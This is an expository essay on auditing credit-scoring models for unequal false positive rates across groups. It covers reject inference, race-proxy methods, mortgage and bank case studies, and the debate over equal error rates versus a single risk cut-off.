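**Reject inference** means filling in the outcomes of refused applicants. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, describe a version that fits a default model to past loans and uses it to predict each refused applicant's risk. An applicant with a predicted risk of 30 per cent then counts as 0.7 of a repayer. In a variant, borrowers also get a predicted risk in place of their actual outcome. If μ(X) is the predicted risk of someone with characteristics X, the false positive rate becomes

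FPR(g) = E[Ŷ(1 − μ(X)) | G = g] ÷ E[1 − μ(X) | G = g]

where the averages cover all of the group's applicants, including those the lender refused.

As a crude illustration, suppose that the lender knows only each applicant's group and whether the model flags them. Among group B's borrowers, 53.3 per cent of those the model flagged repaid, as did 91.4 per cent of those it passed. Applying these shares to group B's refused applicants adds 373 flagged repayers and 457 passed ones, which raises B's false positive rate from 20 to 28.5 per cent. The same calculation raises A's rate from 10 to 13.6 per cent. The gap grows from 10 to 14.9 percentage points, mainly because the lender had refused a much larger share of group B.

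Reject inference assumes that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption fails if past decision-makers used information outside the records, a possibility that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also raises. For example, a loan officer may have refused someone after a worrying conversation but not recorded it. The method also needs some applicants of every type to have received loans. If the lender never lent to people with a recent bankruptcy, it has no data on how often such borrowers default.

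An auditor who predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid may need to include group membership in the prediction, even when the lender's own model leaves it out. Suppose that group B's members default more often than group A's members with the same recorded characteristics. If the prediction ignores group membership, the auditor will count too many of B's refused applicants as repayers and will usually overstate B's false positive rate.

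**Limits on unobserved differences** can replace the assumption that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) lets the analyst limit how much more or less often they would have defaulted, then finds the highest and lowest false positive rates consistent with that limit. The table applies this method to the running example, again treating the model's flag as the only recorded characteristic.

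| Assumption about refused applicants | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Default as often as similar borrowers | 13.6% | 28.5% | 14.9 points |
| Default 1 to 1.5 times as often | 12.2–13.6% | 23.4–28.8% | 9.8 to 16.6 points |
| Default 1 to 2 times as often | 10.8–13.6% | 17.4–29.0% | 3.8 to 18.3 points |
| No assumption | 9.3–17.3% | 15.2–44.3% | −2.1 to 35.1 points |

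A weak assumption can be enough to show which group has the higher false positive rate. If refused applicants are at least as risky as similar borrowers, with no limit on how much riskier, group B's rate is at least 1 point higher than group A's. But the lender cannot check this assumption against its loan records, so it has to defend it on other grounds.

**Repayment on other debts** offers some evidence about refused applicants. Someone refused a mortgage may have a credit card, and a credit bureau can see whether they pay it. Rambachan and colleagues assume that card and loan outcomes match as often among refused applicants as among borrowers with the same characteristics. If the outcomes match for 90 per cent of borrowers of a certain type, and 30 per cent of refused applicants of that type defaulted on a card, then between 20 and 40 per cent of those applicants would have defaulted on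 the loan. The result is a range because the 10 per cent whose outcomes differ could all have defaulted only on the card, or all only on the loan.

The assumption is questionable, because someone who keeps up with card payments might have fallen behind if they also had a mortgage to pay. People with no other debts have no repayment record to use, so if they are more common in one group, the method will provide less information about that group.

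**Loan officers of differing leniency** provide a kind of natural experiment. Suppose two officers see the same mix of applicants. The lenient officer approves 90 per cent, and 9 per cent of all her applicants get a loan and default. If everyone had received a loan, between 9 and 19 per cent would have defaulted, depending on how many of the 10 per cent she refused would have done so. The strict officer approves 50 per cent, and 3 per cent of all his applicants get a loan and default. Because his applicants are like hers, between 6 and 16 per cent of them must be people he refused who would have defaulted. That is 12 to 32 per cent of those he refused. Based on his records alone, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

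This method works only if applicants are assigned to officers at random and the officer affects approval but not repayment. An officer who also negotiates easier terms breaks the second condition. Studies of courts often use the method because many courts assign cases to judges at random. It is less useful to a lender that uses one model for every application, because no applicant can then get a more lenient decision-maker by chance. Rambachan and colleagues mention another source of variation in credit, which is that American states changed their banking rules at different times.

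### Results from an Australian bank

Two studies used personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. Both count a loan as defaulted if the borrower defaulted within five months, rather than the usual two years. The bank knew the outcome only for "funded" applications, which it had approved and whose terms the applicant had accepted. Some unfunded applicants had therefore turned the bank down. They may have had better offers elsewhere, so unfunded applicants may not have been riskier than funded ones.

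Coston and colleagues used 7,414 applications from new customers, of which the bank had funded 44.9 per cent. About 2 per cent of the funded loans defaulted. People from disadvantaged regions made 21.7 per cent of the applications but received 19.7 per cent of the funded loans. To simulate outcomes for every applicant, the researchers estimated each person's chances of receiving a loan and of defaulting, then drew artificial decisions and defaults from those chances. They trained models using only the outcomes of funded loans, and tested them on all applicants and on funded applicants alone.

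Testing on funded applicants alone understated the disparity between regions for every method. It also overstated how well models trained only on funded loans ranked applicants by risk. Models that used reject inference ranked the full set of applicants better than any model trained only on funded loans.

The experiment shows how much the choice of sample matters, but it is indirect evidence about false positive rates. Coston and colleagues measured disparity as the difference in average predicted risk between groups, which does not depend on who repaid. The experiment also favoured reject inference, because the simulated defaults depended only on recorded characteristics, as the method assumes.

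Rambachan and colleagues used 372,346 loan applications, about a third of them funded, to test how large unobserved differences between funded and unfunded applicants would have to be to change a conclusion. They built a score from funded loans and compared applicants above and below the median income. The score's mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, was 0.169 for the lower-income half and 0.136 for the higher. This gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same characteristics.

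These errors are oddly large, since predicting a 2 per cent risk for everybody when 2 per cent of loans default gives a mean squared error of about 0.02. Either the score's predicted risks were far too high, or the test sample had a much higher share of defaulters than the loan book. If the predicted risks were too high, the error may be larger for lower-income applicants only because the score rated them as riskier, not because it was less informative about them.

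A second comparison, which is closer to false positive rates, used the area under the curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off (0.5 is guessing). The areas were nearly equal, at 0.616 for lower-income applicants and 0.603 for higher-income ones. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.25 times as likely to default, the ranges were 0.581–0.654 and 0.567–0.653, which overlap almost completely. But equal areas do not imply equal false positive rates, because a single cut-off can still flag a larger share of the repayers in a group with higher predicted risks.

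Selective labels affect the model as well as the audit, because lenders often build credit models from accepted applicants only (Atif and Giudici, 2026, *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*). Rambachan and colleagues built a second score that allowed for unfunded applicants being up to twice as likely to default as funded ones. If the bank had funded only the safest third of applications, using this score instead of the ordinary one would have changed its decision on 10.1 per cent of applications.

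### People who applied for more than one mortgage

Some applicants refused by one lender get a loan from another, so their repayment can be observed. Elzayn and colleagues used such applicants to study the American mortgage market. The federal application data include race but not repayment, so the researchers linked them to payment records, which cover about two thirds of the market but lack race. They matched loans by date, amount, postcode and type, and kept only unique matches, which accounted for between 47 and 67 per cent of the payment records each year.

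The application data do not identify people, so the researchers looked for clusters of nearly identical applications, usually pairs. To check whether these came from the same person, they used the fact that one person cannot take out two first mortgages on the same property. If both applications in a pair were approved, two different people would often take out two loans, but one person never would. The researchers estimate that about 92 per cent of the clusters each come from one person. They do not know what share of all repeat applicants they found.

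Some of these people had at least one approval, took out a loan and did not default within two years. The draft of May 2024 reports that at least one lender had refused about half of the White applicants among them and more than two thirds of the Black applicants, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Among people who did default, Black and White applicants were about equally likely to have had every application approved.

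The version that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia published in February 2025, *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025), gives a much smaller gap. Among repeat applicants who did not default, Black applicants were 6 percentage points more likely than White ones to have been refused at least once. Among defaulters, the rates were still nearly equal, with about 15 per cent of each group approved every time. These figures cover mortgages made from 2018 to 2021, when both gaps shrank. The two versions use the same formula, so their estimates presumably differ because they count different applications. The 6-point figure is the one to use, but it is imprecise, given that the estimated gap fell by two thirds between drafts.

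The study also looked at borrowers it treats as being on the margin of getting a loan, because they had received both an approval and a refusal. Among these borrowers, Black and Hispanic people defaulted more often than White people. That does not fit with lenders holding Black applicants to a higher standard, though the larger share of refusals among Black repayers might suggest they did. The researchers offer several explanations: programmes to lend to more minority borrowers, default models that underestimate Black applicants' risk, and lenders who care about more than default.

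Both findings can hold at once, because a lender that applies one cut-off to everybody can still refuse different shares of repayers. In an invented example in the 2024 draft, such a lender refuses 5/11 of one group's would-be repayers, or 45 per cent. The other group's share should be 2/7, or 29 per cent. (The draft prints 1/7, the result of a slip in the arithmetic.)

The 6-point gap describes the combined decisions of many lenders, human and automated, about a selected group of people, so it is not the false positive rate gap of any model. Everyone in this group applied at least twice and eventually got a loan, which excludes people who gave up after one refusal and people who applied once and succeeded. If Black applicants are more likely to give up after a refusal, the study understates the gap.

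The measure also depends on how often people apply. If every lender independently refused 30 per cent of repayers, 51 per cent of repayers who applied to two lenders would be refused at least once, as would 66 per cent of those who applied to three. A group that applied more often would therefore appear to fare worse even if every lender treated it the same as other groups. Most clusters are pairs, so this probably explains only part of the gap.

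The Philadelphia Fed's *Mortgage Fairness Explorer*, an online companion to the study, gives the results by state and year, and for women and men as well as racial groups. Its definitions describe the measure as a difference in the probability of denial, which readers could mistake for a difference in ordinary refusal rates. The measure is the difference in the chance of at least one refusal. State figures need caution because the published study includes any state with at least five Black repeat applicants who repaid, and five people are too few for a reliable rate.

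### When the lender does not know who belongs to which group

The mortgage study was possible because American law requires mortgage lenders to record applicants' race. The law generally forbids lenders to ask about race for most other consumer loans. Data on race is also scarce outside lending. Osoba and colleagues report that LinkedIn has it for about 6 per cent of its American members, who volunteered it in a survey.

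Analysts often estimate race from a person's surname and address instead. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census figures on how people with a given surname divide among racial and ethnic groups. It then adjusts these shares according to where each group lives:

P(group | surname, address) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(address | group)

Suppose that 40 per cent of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 60 per cent to group A, and that 0.3 per cent of all B's members and 0.1 per cent of A's live in a certain neighbourhood. For someone with that surname in that neighbourhood, multiplying the surname share by the neighbourhood share gives 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012 for B and 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for A. The probability of belonging to B is therefore 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.0006), or two thirds. The formula assumes that surname and address are independent within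 each group. Osoba and colleagues list other known weaknesses, including lower accuracy for some ages and categories too narrow for many people's identities.

The simplest way for an auditor to use these probabilities is to assign everybody to their most likely group. Another is to weight people by their probabilities, so that a repayer with a 60 per cent probability of belonging to B counts as 0.6 of a person in B's rate and 0.4 in A's. LinkedIn uses weights, partly to avoid labelling any individual. A third way is to regress the model's flags on the probabilities and use the slope as the estimate of the gap. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) compares these methods with a maximum-likelihood estimator and shows that they all give the same answer when race is known for certain.

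They can disagree badly when groups are uncertain. Suppose the 10,600 repayers in the running example live in two areas. One contains 1,200 members of B and 800 of A, and the other 400 of B and 8,200 of A. The auditor knows these proportions but not who belongs to which group. The true gap is 10 points in both rows of the table, and only the pattern of the model's flags differs.

| Whom the model flags | Most likely group | Weighting | Regression |
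|---|---|---|---|
| In both areas, 20% of B's repayers and 10% of A's | 5.5 points | 3.7 points | 10 points |
| 23.8% of all repayers in the first area and 8.7% in the second, whatever their group | 15.1 points | 10 points | 27.3 points |

In the first row, members of B are flagged more often than their neighbours from A. Weighting misses this difference because it gives neighbours the same probability of belonging to B, which mixes their outcomes. Regression estimates the difference correctly because it assumes that flags depend on group and not area. In the second row, flags depend only on area, so weighting gives the right result, while regression wrongly attributes the whole difference between areas to group membership. Assigning people to their most likely group produces errors in opposite directions in the two rows.

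Real surnames and addresses distinguish people more finely than two areas do, which reduces all these errors. But a credit model may well use features that vary both between neighbourhoods and between groups within them. An auditor who knows only the proxy cannot tell which pattern prevails. *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026) studies when the probabilities are enough to determine a lending disparity among applicants with the same credit characteristics. When they are not enough, the data still restrict the disparity to a range, much as they do for refused applicants.

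Census proportions describe a neighbourhood's residents, but a false positive rate covers only loan applicants who would repay. Suppose 60 per cent of a neighbourhood's borrowers belong to group B and the rest to group A. If 80 per cent of B and 90 per cent of A repay, B makes up 57 per cent of the repayers, so using 60 per cent would give B's members slightly too much weight.

### Getting more from a few complete records

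A small sample in which the auditor knows both group and outcome can do a good deal to check these estimates. Its weakness is a wide margin of error, which semi-supervised methods reduce by adding a large number of incomplete records. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, handle the case where everyone's group is known but most outcomes are missing. Within each group, they use the complete records to predict the outcome from the model's score and other information. They then fill in the missing outcomes with these predictions and compute the false positive rate as

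FPR(g) = (share flagged − share flagged who default) ÷ (1 − share who default)

The estimate approaches the true rate as the sample grows, even if the predictions are inaccurate for individual people, provided they are made using the score and the flag as the paper prescribes. In two medical audits, the method cut the variance by about half, which narrows a confidence interval by roughly 30 per cent.

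The method does not by itself solve either of the lender's problems. It cannot fill in missing groups, and it assumes that outcomes are missing completely at random, whereas a lender chooses whom to refuse. LinkedIn has also had trouble with missing groups. Osoba and colleagues tried to correct for survey respondents being volunteers, but their corrected estimates had the right direction and an unreliable size.

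A lender could make the assumption true by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it gave loans to 120 of group B's 1,200 refused applicants, chosen by lottery, the other 1,080 outcomes would be missing at random within that group. The lender could use the 120 repayment records to estimate outcomes for all 1,200, and a semi-supervised method might make the estimate more precise. The extra defaults would harm both the lender and the borrowers who could not repay.

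## The case for equal false positive rates

Suppose a lender has good data and knows that its model flags 20 per cent of group B's repayers as likely defaulters, and 10 per cent of group A's. The lender cannot settle whether this gap is unfair by gathering more statistics. People who think it is unfair argue that a lender can ask only that borrowers repay on the agreed terms, which repayers do, or would have done. A repayer whom the lender refuses therefore loses a loan through no fault of their own. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable, because no model predicts perfectly. But if they are twice as common among group B's repayers, the lender's uncertainty harms them more often than it harms people in group A who behave in the same way.

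Mitchell and colleagues associate this idea with the people whom a model judges, because it treats people alike when they are alike in what they go on to do. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, give a more general principle, under which a rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects. How this applies to a lender depends on what justifies lending to one person and refusing another.

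*Fair Equality of Chances*, a conference summary of the theory, considers two possible justifications. If the justification is whether a person would repay, the principle requires equalised odds, which for repayers means equal false positive rates across groups. If the justification is instead the lender's decision, people who get the same decision must be equally likely to repay, whatever their group. The case for equal false positive rates therefore depends on the premise that actual repayment, not predicted repayment, gives someone a claim to a loan.

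### Who pays for poor predictions

Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal false positive rates, which they call "equal opportunity", give lenders a reason to improve their predictions. A lender that only maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to predict well for a small group. It then refuses many people in the group who would have repaid, and they bear the loss but cannot improve the model. Under equal false positive rates, the lender has to approve more of these people. Because it cannot tell them apart from defaulters, it also approves more defaulters and loses money until its predictions improve. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the group to the decision-maker.

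In the running example, the lender would have to approve 160 more of B's repayers to bring the group's false positive rate down to 10 per cent. If 30 per cent of the people it newly approved defaulted, it would have to approve about 229 people to reach 160 repayers, and about 69 of them would default. If a better model cut that share to 10 per cent, only about 18 would default. The lender therefore has a reason to pay for better data on group B, which it lacked when the harm from its errors fell on B's repayers.

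But the lender does not bear the whole cost. The extra defaulters end up in debt, and the lender may close part of the gap in false positive rates by refusing more of A's repayers. The incentive also does little good if better data on group B do not exist or cost more than they save.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested their criterion on a sample of 301,536 American TransRisk credit scores from 2003, which the credit bureau TransUnion produced with a model from the company FICO. The Federal Reserve had published the data in a 2007 report to Congress. According to Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example from a software toolkit, the data on race were self-reported and came from the Social Security Administration. The study compared Asian, black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people.

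A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. This is much broader than default on one new loan. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for loans at the best rates, about 18 per cent of people defaulted on some account, but only about 2 per cent would have defaulted on a given new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because a higher default rate makes the differences between criteria easier to see. It also provided outcomes for people a particular lender would have refused, as long as they had some other account.

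They then imagined a lender that breaks even on people with an 18 per cent risk of default. Such a lender loses about 4.6 times as much on a loan to a defaulter as it earns on a loan to a repayer. They calculated the most profitable cut-offs under five rules. The table restates these with default as the positive outcome.

| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group has its own most profitable cut-off | 100% |
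| Race-blind | One cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal false positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Equal false positive and true positive rates | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal refusal rates | 69.8% |

Under the first two rules, black people who would not default found it significantly harder to get a loan than other non-defaulters did, so their false positive rate was higher, even when the lender ignored race. Under equal refusal rates, black non-defaulters found it easier than others. Equal opportunity removed the difference by design, at a cost of 7.2 per cent of the maximum profit, compared with 30.2 per cent for equal refusal rates.

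Equalised odds cost the lender more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people. To equalise both kinds of error, the lender has to predict default in every group as badly as it does in the group that is hardest to predict, partly by using a lottery for people with middling scores. It also lends more cautiously, so non-defaulters in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

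These results were calculated from old scores rather than observed after a lender changed its rules. The profit shares depend on the 18 per cent break-even point and the broad definition of default, so they are a poor guide to what parity would cost a lender today. The ranking of the rules is more informative. Maximum profit must come first, and equal opportunity can never cost more than equalised odds, because it imposes only one of the two conditions that equalised odds requires. The low profit under equal refusal rates is specific to these data and reflects how much default rates differed between the groups.

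### Why not equal refusal rates

Supporters of parity usually prefer it to equal refusal rates because it allows refusal rates to differ where default rates differ. A perfect model would refuse every defaulter and no repayers, so its false positive rate would be zero in every group. Requiring equal refusal rates would rule this model out whenever one group defaulted more often than another. In the running example, a perfect model would refuse 1,000 people in group A (10 per cent) and 400 in group B (20 per cent). To refuse the same share of both groups without changing the total, the lender would have to turn away 167 of A's repayers and lend to 167 of B's defaulters.

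Hardt and colleagues also point out that a lender could refuse the same percentage of applicants in each group while choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other. This could happen without ill will if the lender had little data on the second group. Requiring equal false positive rates would usually expose the problem, because for the same number of refusals, careless selection refuses more people who would have repaid.

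Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing how each mistake harms the applicant. A wrongful refusal denies them a chance to improve their social and economic position. A loan they cannot repay leaves them in debt and makes it harder to borrow later, which can be worse than a refusal. Equal approval rates can therefore harm the group they are meant to help, if more of its members default. The paper notes that this argument would fail in a field such as college admissions, where applicants always prefer to be admitted.

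They also reject equal predictive value. A lender can satisfy it when the same share of approved borrowers repay in each group, yet still refuse far more of one group's repayers. Most machine-learning models come close to it without special effort, so adopting it as the standard would change lending little. They recommend equalised odds, which goes further than false positive rate parity because it also protects people from loans they cannot repay.

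Their way of measuring it has a flaw, though. As printed, the formula subtracts the difference in one error rate from the difference in the other, then takes the absolute value of the result. Suppose a model refuses 10 per cent of A's repayers and 20 per cent of B's, and approves 40 per cent of A's defaulters and 50 per cent of B's. Both error rates are higher for group B, but the two differences cancel and the measure is zero, which Kozodoi and colleagues interpret as perfect fairness. Hardt and colleagues are most concerned about this case, in which the lender predicts a group's behaviour badly. Taking the absolute value of each difference before adding them would fix the problem.

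In legal scholarship, *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* argues that fair-lending law has focused on differences in approvals and interest rates and neglected differences in how accurately models identify creditworthy applicants. This argument supports measuring each group's false positive rate, but a lender could respond by improving its predictions without making the rates exactly equal.

### What lay people choose

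In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no training in AI to devise their own tests of whether a credit model was fair. The model used the German Credit data and classified applicants as good or bad credit risks. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants first described fairness in their own words. The researchers then explained eight existing criteria, including equal opportunity, and helped participants turn their ideas into measurable tests.

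The participants produced 47 criteria. Three people proposed measuring the share of applicants with good credit whom the model wrongly classifies as bad. This is the false positive rate, though the researchers call it the false negative rate because they count good credit as positive. These three participants wanted the overall rate and did not compare groups. Another participant asked for parity, requiring that unskilled workers with good credit be as likely to get a good rating as people in other jobs.

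The study is therefore better evidence that people care about wrongful refusals than that they want wrongful refusals to be equally common in every group. Luo and colleagues say that the three participants arrived at their measure independently, but the participants had already been given an explanation of equal opportunity that included the measure's complement, the share of good borrowers whom the model rates correctly. The largest set of criteria, 18 of the 47, concerned which features the model may use and how much weight it may give them. For example, several participants wanted to exclude gender. The study had only 18 participants, recruited through a university, so it cannot show how common any of these views is.

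### The objection from luck

Mitchell and colleagues report the argument that a lender should group people by its prediction rather than by whether they repay, because when it makes its decision it knows the prediction but not the outcome. Supporters of parity can reply that courts do not know which defendants are innocent either, but if a court convicted innocent people from one group twice as often as innocent people from another, those in the first group would have a serious complaint. The lender also does not have to identify individual repayers in advance, since parity concerns only the rates, which it can estimate from past loans.

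The objection is harder to answer when repayment depends partly on luck. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a plainly fair and optimal algorithm can have unequal false positive rates even if the groups have the same base rate. In an invented lending example, everyone in group C has a 20 per cent chance of default. Group D has the same overall default rate, but half its members have a 5 per cent chance and half have a 35 per cent chance. The lender knows each person's exact chance and refuses anyone above 25 per cent. It therefore refuses nobody in C and half of D, including 41 per cent of the people in D who would repay.

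No model could predict better than this one, yet its false positive rates differ by 41 percentage points between the groups. The repayers whom the lender refused had the same 35 per cent risk of default as the defaulters it refused, and differed only in having better luck. It is hard to see why the lender wronged the repayers it refused but not the defaulters.

One reply is to change who counts as a repayer, so that the people with a claim to a loan are those whose real chance of default was below the cut-off at the time of the decision. The lender in this case refused none of these people in either group, so this version of parity avoids the objection. However, it is harder to calculate than the ordinary rate because loan records do not show real chances of default.

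Another reply is that much of what looks like luck is missing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes what the philosopher Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict repayment, so those who would repay have trouble showing it. If two applicants with the same predicted risk differ only in whether their employer later closes, the difference is luck, but if one has savings that the lender never asked about, the lender could have told them apart by asking.

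The strength of the luck objection therefore depends on how much of a gap comes from luck and how much from misjudgment. Loan records do not settle this, because lucky repayers and misjudged ones look the same in them. The objection defeats the claim that every gap is unfair, but it does not answer the complaint of repayers whom the lender could have recognised with better data.

### The objection from tainted outcomes

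Testing for parity assumes that repayment records are accurate, but past discrimination can affect them. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrant communities that relied on informal loans. A credit history that counts only bank loans leaves out the debts these borrowers repaid. Testing for parity can help reveal this problem, because if the missing history makes good borrowers look risky, the model will flag more of the group's repayers and the group's false positive rate will rise.

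Parity is much less useful when unfair treatment has affected the outcome itself, for instance when unfair loan terms caused some of the defaults. Suppose lenders charged group B higher interest, and 100 of its 400 defaulters would have repaid on group A's terms. The false positive rate leaves these people out, because they did default. If the model flagged 70 of them, counting all 100 as repayers would raise B's rate from 20 per cent to 390 out of 1,700, or about 23 per cent, so the measured gap would understate the unfairness. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan make the broader point in *Fairness and Machine Fairness* that equalised odds can miss unfairness when a person's protected characteristics have affected their qualifications.

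Hardt and colleagues accept part of this objection. They warn that the outcome may be unreliable or biased, and that choosing a good measure takes knowledge of the field. Supporters can add that calibration and equal predictive value use the same records and so have the same weakness. Requiring equal refusal rates avoids this weakness but could lead the lender to approve people who, for whatever reason, cannot repay on the terms offered.

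Past injustice can also be a reason to care more about unequal errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the user could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. They argue that using such a model reinforces existing injustice, especially if that injustice is why the model works badly. This view supports better predictions for the group, but not necessarily equal false positive rates, and it does not help people whom unfair terms have already pushed into default.

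Helping them means changing the loans or what follows a missed payment. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) simulates such changes using American mortgage data. It compares moving the lender's cut-off with softening the later effects of late payment, either for everyone or only for disadvantaged groups. The best choice depends on how difficult the wider changes are and on how the policymaker weighs equity against efficiency. Even a policymaker who cares more about efficiency may sometimes do best by helping only the disadvantaged group.

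## The case for one cut-off and against equal error rates

Suppose two applicants from different groups each have a 15 per cent chance of default. A lender that uses one cut-off for everybody gives them the same answer. Defenders of this rule hold that a fair lender estimates each person's risk as accurately as it can and then treats people with the same risk alike. They do not regard it as a fault in the lender's decisions if the two groups' false positive rates differ as a result.

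The cut-off itself comes from weighing gains against losses. Suppose the lender earns m when a borrower repays and loses l when a borrower defaults. A loan to someone with default risk r then has an expected return of (1 − r)m − rl, which is positive when

r < m ÷ (m + l)

If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the cut-off is a default risk of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. The applicant's group does not appear in the formula. A lender that refused members of group B at a risk of 15 per cent would give up profitable loans, and one that accepted them at 25 per cent would expect to lose money.

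Corbett-Davies and Goel extend this reasoning from the lender's profit to the welfare of borrowers. A borrower benefits from a loan but is harmed by default, through fees, penalties and a damaged credit record. Wider effects, such as the fall in the value of neighbouring houses after a foreclosure, are felt mostly in the borrower's own community. If these benefits and harms are about the same for everyone, the cut-off that does the most good overall also does the most good for each community. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that this may not be the cut-off that earns a bank the most.

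### How one cut-off produces a gap

Treating applicants with equal risk equally can lead to unequal false positive rates. In this example, which uses new figures, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. The lender's model gives everyone a predicted risk of either 5 or 30 per cent, and these predictions are calibrated in both groups. The lender refuses everyone above 20 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
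|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 5 per cent risk | 800, of whom 760 would repay | 500, of whom 475 would repay |
| Applicants at 30 per cent risk | 200, of whom 140 would repay | 500, of whom 350 would repay |
| All who would repay | 900 | 825 |
| False positive rate | 140 ÷ 900 = 15.6% | 350 ÷ 825 = 42.4% |

The gap in false positive rates is almost 27 percentage points, although the lender accepts everyone at 5 per cent risk and refuses everyone at 30 per cent, whatever their group. The gap arises because group B has more people at 30 per cent risk, most of whom would repay.

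To close the gap, the lender would have to treat people with the same risk differently. It could lend to about 317 of B's 500 riskier applicants while still refusing all 200 of A's, or it could refuse about 255 of A's safer applicants while accepting all of B's.

Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The margin is the cut-off, where a slightly stricter or looser standard would change the decision. A false positive rate averages over all repayers, including people far from the margin, so it depends on a group's mix of risks as well as on the lender's standard. If 500 more people at 5 per cent risk applied from group B, its false positive rate would fall from 42.4 to 26.9 per cent, even if the lender's decisions on the first 1,000 applicants stayed the same. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a similar example from criminal justice, where prosecutors start charging more black people with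 minor drug offences. If courts release these low-risk defendants before trial, the false positive rate for black defendants falls, even though the new charging policy arguably harms black people.

They also studied real defendants, using the COMPAS records from Broward County. About 21 per cent of black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. The researchers' own risk estimates ranked the two groups about equally well (0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white ones, where 0.5 is guessing), but a single cut-off still gave black defendants a much higher false positive rate. With a cut-off of 25 per cent, the least costly way to equalise the rates would be to move it to about 31 per cent for black defendants and 17 per cent for white ones. (The paper prints these two figures the wrong way round. A lower cut-off for black defendants would widen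 the gap.)

The researchers then deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse. They merged low-risk and high-risk people and assigned them all the group's average risk, which moved many of them below the cut-off. The false positive rates became equal only when the ranking measure had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A lower false positive rate can therefore result from a worse model.

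In a 2023 revision of the paper, written with three more co-authors, Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that if everyone agrees on the costs and benefits of each decision, the best policy is a single cut-off. They also prove that this policy violates equal false positive rates for "almost every" set of continuous risk distributions, in the mathematical sense that distributions drawn at random would have no chance of being exceptions. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it counts even a gap of a hundredth of a point as a violation, but does not establish how large the gap will be for a particular lender.

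### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that links the false positive rate to the default rate. Suppose that a group has N members and a default rate of p. It then has pN defaulters, and the model flags TPR × pN of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, the model flags (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV repayers for every defaulter it flags. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N repayers gives the rate:

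FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The running example of 12,000 past borrowers confirms this. The last row shows what would happen if group B kept its own default rate but had group A's positive predictive value and true positive rate.

| | Default rate | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 0.111 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Group B | 20% | 0.25 | 1.143 | 0.7 | 20% |
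| Group B with A's PPV and TPR | 20% | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 22.5% |

If the positive predictive value is 40 per cent and the true positive rate is 60 per cent in both groups, then with default rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the false positive rates must be 10 and 22.5 per cent, whatever the model or cut-off. Liang proves the same identity with repayment as the positive outcome, so that p is the share who repay.

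The impossibility result follows directly. If two groups have different default rates, a model cannot give them the same positive predictive value, the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, except in two cases. In the first, the model never flags a repayer, so the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their default rates. In the second, which is useless in practice, the model never flags a defaulter, so the true positive rate is zero in both groups, and the model can flag any share of repayers.

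A lender can equalise both false positive rates and positive predictive values across groups, but only if the true positive rates differ. In the running example, suppose the lender wanted a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a positive predictive value of 40 per cent in both groups. It would catch 60 per cent of A's defaulters but only 26.7 per cent of B's. The impossibility result therefore rules out combining equal predictive values with equalised odds, but not with false positive rate parity alone.

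Chouldechova also describes a similar result by Kleinberg and colleagues for predicted risks instead of decisions. If the groups' default rates differ and prediction is imperfect, calibrated scores cannot have both the same average for repayers in both groups and the same average for defaulters in both groups. In the two-class case, repayers' average predicted risk is 8.9 per cent in group A and 15.6 per cent in group B, even though every predicted risk is accurate.

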